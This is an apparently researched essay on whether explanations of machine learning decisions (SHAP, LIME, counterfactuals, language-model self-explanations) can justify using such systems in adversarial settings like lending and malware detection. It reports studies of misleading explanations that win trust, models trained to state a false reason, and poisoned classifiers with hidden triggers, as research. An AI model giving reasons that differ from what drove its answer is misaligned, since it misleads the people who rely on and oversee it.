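# Whether explanations of machine learning decisions can justify their use in high-stakes adversarial settings

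## What is an explanation of a machine learning decision, and what would it have to justify?

An explanation of a machine learning decision is any account, computed or written, of why a learned system gave a particular output. Organisations use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, who gets bail and which file on a computer is dangerous. Many people think this is acceptable as long as the system can explain its decisions. It is hard to tell whether they are right while the words "explanation" and "justify" remain vague. "Explanation" covers several products that have little in common, and "justify" can apply to a belief, a policy or a decision to refuse one person.

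### How a learned model reaches a decision

Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. In supervised learning, the most common form, developers collect past cases with known outcomes. They describe each case by a row of numbers, called input features, and a label. For a loan applicant, the features could be age, income, existing debt and years in the current job, and the label could be "repaid" or "defaulted". A training algorithm then adjusts a function f until its outputs match the labels well. To assess a new applicant, the bank applies f to her features x. The output y = f(x) is either a yes or no, or a risk score that the bank compares with a cut-off, so the bank can refuse an applicant without anyone having written down why it should.

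In an example from *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), a bank's model refuses a loan to a Mr. Smith. In a second case, a detector flags a file as malicious, and a malware analyst wants to know why before she acts on it. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, gives this as a typical use of explanations. The detector's features might be the permissions the file requests and the network traffic it produces.

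People call a large model of this sort a black box, although its developers can often look at every number inside it. Seeing the numbers doesn't help them much, and modern language models contain hundreds of billions of adjustable ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Building the model from simple parts doesn't solve the problem either. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the features. Anyone can follow a single small tree, but Nadeem and colleagues describe a tool that let analysts explore the paths of about 100 such trees at once, and they judge that it made the model no easier to decipher.

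### Explanations after the fact, and models that people can read

One response is to leave the black box unchanged and run a second method afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation. This method takes the input x and the decision y, can query f any number of times, and returns an explanation E(x, y). Most such explanations are local, meaning that they explain a single decision rather than the whole function.

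A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the decision. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Their method, LIME, gets these numbers by fitting a simple model to the flu model's behaviour around that case. A counterfactual explanation instead states a change to the input that would have changed the decision.

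Language models have added a third kind of explanation, the self-explanation, in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. The model may write these reasons before the answer, as a chain of intermediate steps, or afterwards on request. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same process generates both the answer and the reasons, and that this process has no access to information about how it works.

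The table gives one sentence of each kind for each case. The attribution and the counterfactual for Mr. Smith follow Bordt and colleagues, and the other sentences are invented to match. In the last row, the bank and the security team are assumed to use language models.

| | Refused loan | Flagged file |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Mr. Smith's low income contributed most to the refusal. | The request for administrator rights added 0.4 to the file's malware score. |
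| Counterfactual explanation | Mr. Smith would have received the loan if his income had been €10,000 higher. | The detector would have passed the file if it had not contacted an outside server. |
| Self-explanation | "I declined the application because the income looks too low to cover the repayments." | "I flagged the file because it hides part of its code." |

Each of these sentences has a different limitation. Mr. Smith can't learn from the attribution how much more he would have to earn. The counterfactual includes that amount, but it leaves out every other change that might have worked as well. The self-explanation is the easiest to understand, but unlike the other two, it isn't tied to the decision by any calculation.

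The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can read its decision procedure. Suppose the bank used this list: refuse if debts exceed 40% of yearly income; otherwise refuse if the applicant missed a payment in the past year; otherwise grant the loan. Mr. Smith could work through the list himself and get the bank's answer. He would need no separate explanation, because the list is the decision procedure.

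The label "interpretable" is not always reliable, though. Nadeem and colleagues found a security tool whose makers called its decision tree interpretable although nothing seemed to limit the tree's size. They also found studies that had replaced feature names with integers, which turns a readable model back into a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language models weight the words of their input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

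### Two kinds of adversarial setting

In computer security, "adversarial" refers to an outside attacker, such as someone who writes a malicious file and wants it to get past the detector. Nadeem and colleagues therefore count the adversary as a third party with a use for explanations. The other two, the analyst who works with the model and the designers who built it, are on the same side. An attacker can study explanations to find the model's weak points, or can attack the explanation component itself and alter what the analyst sees.

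The loan case is adversarial, even without an attacker, because the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it want different things. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with cooperative settings, where everyone shares a goal, such as when developers debug a model, scientists explore data, or a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In their terms, the bank is normally the explanation provider and Mr. Smith is the decision subject. The explanation recipient may be Mr. Smith or an examiner, a third party who checks the system or its explanations on his behalf. The bank can foresee that Mr. Smith might use the explanation against it, so it has little incentive to explain truthfully how the model works. It also controls both the model and the method that explains it.

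A single case can involve both kinds of conflict. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that people who understand how a model decides can change their attributes to get the result they want. A bank might withhold detail, saying that applicants would game the system, and an applicant could reasonably suspect that the bank is protecting itself from complaints. An outsider may find it difficult to tell which of them is right.

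### What might need justifying

The analyst looking at the flagged file needs grounds for believing that it is malicious. A bank's board or a regulator asks more broadly whether the bank may run the model on its applicants at all. Mr. Smith mostly cares about his own refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues drew part of this distinction when they separated trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use.

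Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification" for the broader question of whether the decision to use a model is defensible for the whole population it may affect. They distinguish epistemic justification, which means having good grounds for believing that the system's outputs are correct, from moral justification, which means having good grounds for holding that an organisation may use the system on the people it affects. Moral justification includes fairness, legitimacy and those people's well-being. Epistemic justification is nearly a precondition of moral justification, since a model that is often wrong will almost inevitably treat people unfairly, but it isn't sufficient. A hospital could predict health costs very accurately and still do wrong by using those predictions to decide who needs care, because costs are a poor measure of need.

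The usual evidence for epistemic justification is a track record on test cases. This suits reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. A track record is informative only if the cases the model is used on resemble the test cases, and a difference between them is called distribution shift. According to Huang and Grote, the developers and the organisation are responsible for showing that a model is reliable, and ordinary applicants can't reasonably be expected to do the statistics themselves.

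For a single decision they distinguish two further purposes, recourse and contestability. Recourse concerns what the person could change to get a better decision next time. Contestability is an affected person's ability to use the information given to demand that a decision already made be revoked, where "revoked" also covers a review, a correction or a rerun. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, and does not have to prove the decision wrong.

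An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for the other. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects a candidate named Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. The first counterfactual is good advice but gives him no grounds for complaint. The second gives him a reason to demand a review but doesn't help him when he next applies.

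Their mortgage example separates the individual decision from the deployment of the system. A bank's automated system turns Aisha down because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or old data. Even if the system is reliable and the bank is entitled to use it, Aisha has a legitimate claim to a new decision. Unlike the burden of establishing reliability, the burden of finding this error falls on her. A counterfactual explanation would alert her if it happened to be about the ratio. Asking her to confirm her record would catch the error every time, without any explanation.

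Not everyone accepts these boundaries. Huang and Grote cite Dishaw's opposing view that the justification of an algorithmic decision has to convey the reasons for that particular decision. If Dishaw is right, evidence about the system as a whole could not settle what the bank owes Mr. Smith. The classification of recourse is also disputed. Huang and Grote call it cooperative, because writers on recourse presume that the person accepts the decision and that the recommendation is faithful to the model. Bordt and colleagues place recourse among the adversarial uses, alongside contesting. Their classification seems safer for a refused loan, because a false explanation will not help Mr. Smith next time and he has no obvious way to find out that it is false.

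### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what drove the decision, and persuasive to the degree that it makes people accept the decision, whether or not it is right. Many researchers call persuasiveness plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that authors often conflate it with faithfulness. Neither property guarantees that the decision is correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. An analyst facing a false alarm would want such an explanation.

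An experiment on bail decisions shows that a misleading explanation can win more trust than a faithful one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier that used race and gender, making it from readable if-then rules so that they would know exactly what drove it. They then produced a second set of rules that imitated the classifier's outputs without mentioning race or gender, using instead features that people expect to see, such as previous time in jail. Such imitation can succeed because the missing features correlate with others that remain. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the imitation than when they saw the classifier's real rules, which were a perfectly faithful account of how it worked.

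Faithful explanations can also lower trust in a model with high test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The attribution for one post showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

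Self-explanations can fail in the same way as the imitation rules. *Pando*, a 2026 test of interpretability methods, uses language models trained to decide by one rule and give a different one as the reason. A model whose answer depended on a logging setting might cite tool access instead. This shows that a confident, specific reason can have no overlap with the real one, but because the models were deliberately trained this way, it doesn't show how often ordinary models do the same.

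An explanation can win unjustified support for a model without containing a false statement. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass. The 83 participants saw varying amounts of correct but irrelevant detail. Those who saw the most (accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores, profiles of similar candidates) agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the rest. They also showed more overreliance, meaning they accepted the model's output more often when it was wrong. No participant fully worked out what the model based its predictions on. The sample was small and the model deliberately extreme, so the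 size of the effect may be different in real products.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to do better with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

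Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop requiring perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and they think it should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given use. A rough attribution may be enough for a developer looking for bugs. In their view, the worst case may be a judge who mistakes a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for a model's real reasoning about a defendant.

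## Why do people think that explanations can justify using these systems?

Suppose a malware detector catches 99% of the malicious files in its tests, and nobody objects to its purpose. A security team could still worry about relying on it for three reasons. The 99% is an average, so it doesn't help an analyst identify the files the detector gets wrong. The detector may score well because of some quirk of the test files that new malware won't share. And if the team blocks a customer's harmless program, the customer will want a better reason than that the detector is usually right.

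People who favour explanations think that explanations can address all three worries. They expect an explanation to supply a rationale (reasons that a person can weigh), permit verification (a check on what the model relies on), and supply a justification that the user can give to someone entitled to demand one. The first two mostly serve epistemic justification, and the third mostly serves moral justification. Advocates rarely distinguish these roles. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues, 2023) combines two of them in a single item, which says that explanations help to "rationally justify the model's decisions and detect its errors".

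### Reasons that a person can weigh

The best-known attempt to supply rationales is the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the programme's intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and therefore needs to understand its rationale. One of their examples is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items from a large amount of data. The software often raises false alarms, and the patterns it has learned go out of date. To decide which items to report as evidence, the analyst needs to see whether the material behind a recommendation supports or contradicts her hypothesis.

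DARPA's stated aim was for people to trust a system appropriately, which includes distrusting it when distrust is warranted. It wanted people who had used a system to know when it succeeds, when it fails and how to correct its errors. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified neural networks to learn more explainable features, some built inherently interpretable models, and some developed post-hoc methods like LIME. The evaluation was designed to compare people who used a system with full, partial or no explanations, and people who used a conventional system. It would measure how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they did their task and whether they trusted the system when they should.

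About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, most of them online and without supervision. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, a manager of the programme, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the system was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The finding about wrong decisions is the most important one for the case for giving analysts a detector's reasons, since an analyst gains little from reasons that help her only when the detector is right. The slides don't give effect sizes.

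In one of the studies, a system read scans for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explained each reading by showing the radiologist similar scans from its training. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. That is a success by DARPA's standard, because the explanations showed radiologists how the system would behave, but a more limited one for a doctor diagnosing a patient.

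The programme's planners had assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, but some of the results suggested otherwise. A team at Berkeley used explanation methods to compare the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it had used in training, and corrected some of its mistakes. This raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) are nevertheless cautious about the field as a whole in their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They see no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and they think researchers still lack well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

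### Finding out what a model relies on

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand people's questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Machine learning researchers use his name for models that get the right answers from an accidental cue.

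The standard examples come from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They used a feature attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model from its output to its input. For an image with d pixels and an output f(x), the method gives each pixel p a relevance score R_p, such that the scores add up to the output:

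R_1 + R_2 + … + R_d = f(x)

Coloured in on the image, the scores form a heat map of what the model relied on.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to two classifiers trained on the same public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on test pictures of horses. The heat map for the first, a neural network, covered the horse and its rider. The heat map for the second, an older type of model, concentrated on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag sharply reduced the second model's confidence that the picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse".

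Ordinary testing couldn't have revealed this, because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags. The case matters even more in adversarial settings, because anyone who knew about the tag could have used it to make the model classify a photograph as a horse.

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts them into groups. It found four ways in which the older model recognised horses, two of which relied on the tag. It also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed to recognise horses properly. The network identified some aeroplanes by the padding that software adds at the edge of a picture to make it square, which was usually plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. Changing the padding strongly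 affected the network's answers.

Explanations have also helped people find faults that were planted on purpose. An attacker can poison a classifier's training data so that the classifier gives a wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain trigger, such as a coloured patch. A test set without the trigger will not reveal the problem. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that generates altered pictures resembling the likely trigger, which the user can try on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detection systems alone.

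Some writers expect explanations to deter attacks as well as expose them. Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues write in *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey from the defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that an adversary will find it harder to manipulate a model that has to explain what it is doing. Presumably, they expect tampering to leave a visible trace in the explanation, but they offer no experiment to support their claim.

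### Answering to a court, a regulator or a commander

Some people want explanations so that someone can be held accountable for a decision, rather than to check whether the system is right. Turek's chart of who needs explanations includes soldiers, for whom explanations should "justify actions taken and decisions made", and regulators, who need the system's pattern of decisions to be defensible. The chart also includes after-action reviews, in which a military unit examines what it did and why.

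In computer security, people demand explanations partly as a condition of using learned systems at all. Nadeem and colleagues report that the security industry has been slow to adopt even very accurate models, because people can't understand them or easily check that they are correct and robust. They add that courts won't admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it bears on the case. This is probably too general, since rules of evidence differ between countries, but a defence lawyer can cross-examine an analyst about her reasons, so she needs to be able to give them. Gadepally and colleagues make a similar point about military and intelligence work, where they doubt that a figure for accuracy or confidence will satisfy people making critical decisions.

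The standard for an explanation can be surprisingly low. Gadepally and colleagues call a system explainable if it explains its recommendation in terms a person can understand, "even though the explanation might not fully describe" how the system reached it. A security team could meet that standard and still leave a court with a mistaken idea of why the detector flagged a file.

### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

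Vredenburgh (2022) makes the fullest moral argument in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people "by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

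Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and she sets three conditions for recognising one. The right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and it must do so better than the alternatives would. The burdens it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.

The interest she means is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and navigate their rules. People need to have some say in the rules, to be able to plan how to meet them, and to be able to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years earning a qualification if nobody will correct an error in the final decision.

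Vredenburgh thinks this interest is important because people can't avoid certain institutions. Those at the top of such an institution have authority over everyone else, and knowledge of its rules is scattered among many officials, so errors and abuses are hard to challenge from outside. She compares this to punishment, which most people think is legitimate only if the person had a chance to obey the law. Her argument also covers private institutions if they control goods that people need as a matter of justice, which plausibly includes banks that lend. The argument isn't specific to AI, and her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom human officials prosecute without ever telling him the charge.

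She concludes from this that decision-makers must explain the rule behind a decision, how that rule led to the outcome, and what reasons support the rule. The bank would have to tell Mr. Smith what income it requires and why that requirement is reasonable. She also wants free experts to provide causal explanations of how the system treats the population as a whole.

*No right to an explanation* argues, against Vredenburgh, that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of a particular bureaucratic decision. Even if Vredenburgh is right, her argument shows that certain institutions can't be legitimate without explanations. It doesn't show, and she doesn't claim, that explanations are enough to make a system legitimate.

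### The argument in four premises

The same gap runs through the security literature. If a court refuses unexplained outputs, an explanation is necessary, but it may not be enough. Anyone who wants to use a system because it can explain its decisions needs the bolder claim. In its strongest form, the argument begins with a system that has a good test record and an acceptable purpose, and holds that the explanation supplies whatever is still missing. In an adversarial setting, that takes four premises:

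1. The explanation is faithful.
2. The recipient can tell good reasons from bad ones.
3. What the explanation shows about the cases examined also holds for the cases that an opponent will produce.
4. No party with something to gain has shaped the explanation.

Therefore, the use of the system is justified.

In a cooperative setting, the third premise is only the ordinary assumption that future cases will resemble past ones, and people can usually take the fourth for granted. Both premises need more support when there is an opponent.

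The strands don't all rely on the same premises, so one false premise doesn't necessarily defeat them all. Verification has two columns in the table because finding a fault in a model is much easier than showing that the model has none.

| Premise | Rationale for one decision | Verification: finding a fault | Verification: clearing a model | Justification before others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful | Usually | No, if a test confirms the fault | Yes | Yes |
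| 2. Recipient can judge reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Holds for an opponent's cases | No | No | Yes | Only for future use |
| 4. Not shaped by an interested party | Usually | No, if a test confirms the fault | Yes | Yes |

The horse classifier shows why finding a fault requires few assumptions. Lapuschkin and colleagues added a source tag to a picture of a Ferrari, and the model classified it as a horse. That result confirmed the fault whether the heat map had been faithful or a lucky guess, and it would have done so even if the model's owner had wanted to hide the fault. The researchers only had to recognise that a source tag is a bad reason for calling something a horse. By contrast, a heat map centred on the horse counts in the model's favour only if it is faithful, nobody has arranged for it to look good, and the model will behave the same way on pictures that an opponent has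 chosen.

An analyst assessing an explanation doesn't need the third premise, because she is deciding about only one file. Sometimes she doesn't need the first and fourth either. If the explanation points to a hidden routine that deletes backups, and she opens the file and finds it, she has good grounds for blocking the file even if something else caused the detector to flag it. She can't check the explanation this way when it is a score for a feature that means nothing to her outside the model.

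The premises needed to justify a system to an authority depend on what that authority has to decide. A court reviewing one refused loan needs a true account of that refusal and doesn't have to consider future applicants. A regulator deciding whether the bank may keep using the model also needs the third premise. So does a commander who has read an after-action review and must choose whether to send the same system on another mission. The first and fourth premises matter most for Vredenburgh's purposes, because Mr. Smith can't advocate for himself by planning around a rule that the bank doesn't apply. Her free experts would mainly help with the second premise, since few applicants could judge a lending model's reasons on their own.

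## Do feature attributions and counterfactuals show how a model reached its decision?

The first premise of the argument for explanations is that they are faithful. Yet even a correctly computed explanation can give the reader a wrong idea of what drove the decision. A program derives it from the model by a fixed procedure, which makes it look safer than a written explanation, but someone has to choose that procedure.

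### How programs compute an explanation

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, begins with the applicant's features x. It makes many slightly altered copies of x, perhaps with a higher income or a shorter time in the current job, and runs the bank's model f on each copy. It then finds the simple weighted sum of the features that best reproduces the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to x most heavily. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. They describe how the score changes near x, and they depend on how wide a neighbourhood around x the user chooses and how many copies LIME makes.

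Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the most popular method of this kind, treats the features as the players and divides up the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the other features take the values of people from the reference group. If there are d features, feature j receives

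φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature j switches from the group's values to the applicant's. That change can depend on which other features have already switched, so the formula averages it over all the orders in which they could switch. The results always add up to the gap:

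φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_d = f(x) − (average of f over the reference group)

An exact calculation for a model with d features needs 2^(d−1) sets for each feature, which is more than half a million when d is 20. Programs that work with any model therefore usually rely on random samples.

A counterfactual comes from a search. If c(x) is the decision for x, the program looks for the smallest change v that flips it:

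minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision requires choosing how to measure the size of a change, for instance whether an extra €10,000 of income is a bigger change than two more years in a job. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would have worked. Practical programs usually search near the original input until they find a point with the other decision. This gives a weak counterfactual, which establishes the decision only at that point.

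### One score, two main reasons

Suppose a bank computes a risk score of 10a + 10b, where a is 1 if the applicant has a low income, b is 1 if she lives in a high-risk postcode, and each is otherwise 0. A low-income applicant in a high-risk postcode scores 20. To explain her score with Shapley values, the bank needs a reference group. It could use group A, in which 20% of people have a low income and 90% live in a high-risk postcode, or group B, in which the percentages are reversed.

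| Features set to the applicant's values | Average score, group A | Average score, group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Income only | 10 + 9 = 19 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Postcode only | 2 + 10 = 12 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Both | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Two features can switch in only two orders, so each attribution is the average of two differences. With group A, income receives the average of 19 − 11 and 20 − 12, which is 8, and postcode receives the average of 12 − 11 and 20 − 19, which is 1. With group B, income receives 1 and postcode receives 8. The model, the applicant's score and the average score of 11 are the same in both cases, and both pairs of attributions add up to 9, the difference between her score and the average. Yet a letter based on group A would list her income as the main reason for her score, while a letter based on group B would list her postcode.

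Both calculations are correct. Her income sets her apart from group A, where most people earn more than she does, and her postcode sets her apart from group B. But the 8 doesn't measure how heavily the model relies on income, because the formula gives both features the same weight. LIME would show this, since it recovers the coefficients of a linear model and would give each feature about 10. The counterfactual search would also find the two features tied, because if the bank refuses anyone who scores above 15, changing either one would bring her score down to 10 and get her the loan.

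Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two population groups, in which changing the reference dataset moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. They add that areas such as lending have no clear criteria for choosing the right dataset. Someone who receives only the attributions can't tell that both letters are one-sided, as they could if they saw the formula 10a + 10b.

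### How much explanations vary in practice

Real models have more features and more complicated shapes, which leaves more room for explanations to disagree. Bordt and colleagues measured this disagreement on standard datasets. In one experiment, they used 12 features from US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their model was a gradient boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and it was right for 87% of the test cases. They applied four explanation methods to its prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, whereas DiCE, a method that works from counterfactuals, gave the largest share to capital gains. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and have no reason to agree, and say that this is their point. The explanation a person receives depends on which method someone else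 chose.

Counterfactuals varied at least as much. On German Credit, a dataset that describes loan applicants by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree also worked for logistic regression, a simpler model, even though both models had made the same decision about the applicant and were almost equally accurate (76% for the boosted tree and 74% for logistic regression). So a person who follows the bank's advice might find that it no longer works after the bank updates its model.

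Two further experiments compared explanations of different models. On records of diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ, so this isn't evidence that SHAP misdescribed either model. It is more of a problem for anyone who treats the explanation as a fact about the patient, because the developers could have chosen the other model and got almost the same predictions with different explanations.

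The last experiment matters most for anyone who wants to use explanations to check a model. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on the real diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Even if each explanation described its own model correctly, a doctor would have learned little from them about which model to use. Testing both models on a few dozen patients would have shown which was more accurate. Bordt and colleagues compared charts for individual patients, so their result doesn't establish how often explanations would look this similar elsewhere.

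Researchers had raised similar concerns before. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for heat maps, based on the idea that an explanation can't be faithful if it stays the same when the model changes. Bordt and colleagues argue that such checks can rule out unreasonable methods but can't show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues named the conflict between methods the "disagreement problem" and measured how far methods diverge on the same model and case.

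More recent work has found that a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on a model's refusal of an applicant from the German Credit data. The first run listed her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. The second listed her savings, checking account and credit history. The model classified the applicant as a bad risk with high confidence, and it did not change between the runs.

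The difference came from random sampling. Each run filled in the missing features from a new sample of 100 people, so Alice was compared with a slightly different group each time. SHAP's tutorials commonly use samples of this size. The program may also have sampled different sets of features, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two effects completely. They found this instability across four datasets and several types of model, including in cases where the model was confident. An earlier study they cite found that larger samples make SHAP more stable, but they take longer to compute. Even with samples of 100, explaining decisions about 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

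Replacing the random sample with a summary of the data takes less computation and also makes the runs agree. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduced the variation, but the explanations could be far from those that SHAP gives with the full training data as the reference group. A regulator who only checked that a bank's explanations were repeatable would miss this difference.

### What an attribution can't settle

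Attributions would have a more basic limit even if everyone agreed on a method and a reference group and computing power were unlimited. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). They consider someone who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular case. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would lower her risk score, and an examiner may want to know whether the model responds to the applicant's postcode at all.

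The theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for x minus its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature has the same attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to x.

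The result further assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but a class of only linear models would not.

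The main idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model that uses a single feature, such as income. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score in the reference group. Redrawing the model's curve only at incomes far from hers can change that average, and therefore her attribution, even though her score and the scores of people with similar incomes stay the same. So if the score rises with income near the applicant in one model and falls in another, one can adjust the distant parts of the curves until both models give her the same attribution, and she can't tell from it which model was used.

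Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to choose between two behaviours, such as "falling" and "rising". Specificity is the probability that the test correctly stays with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly detects the second, each for the least favourable model in the class. Under the assumptions above, every such test obeys

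specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, since its specificity and sensitivity are both 0.5. The result also covers attributions of zero, so a zero does not in general prove that a feature doesn't matter, although people tend to read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain criteria for admitting patients had no effect on survival.

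The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so attributions might still work for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues first proved that, for a very simple family of curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time on average. They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and compared the model's real response with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the models there were simple, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

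The same paper describes a cruder approach that does work, which is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than a known rate L. To find out whether a feature can shift the output by at least ε within a distance δ, one tries n random values of the feature. This test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows very quickly with the number of features that may change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Someone with access to the model can easily run these queries, but a refused applicant normally has no such access.

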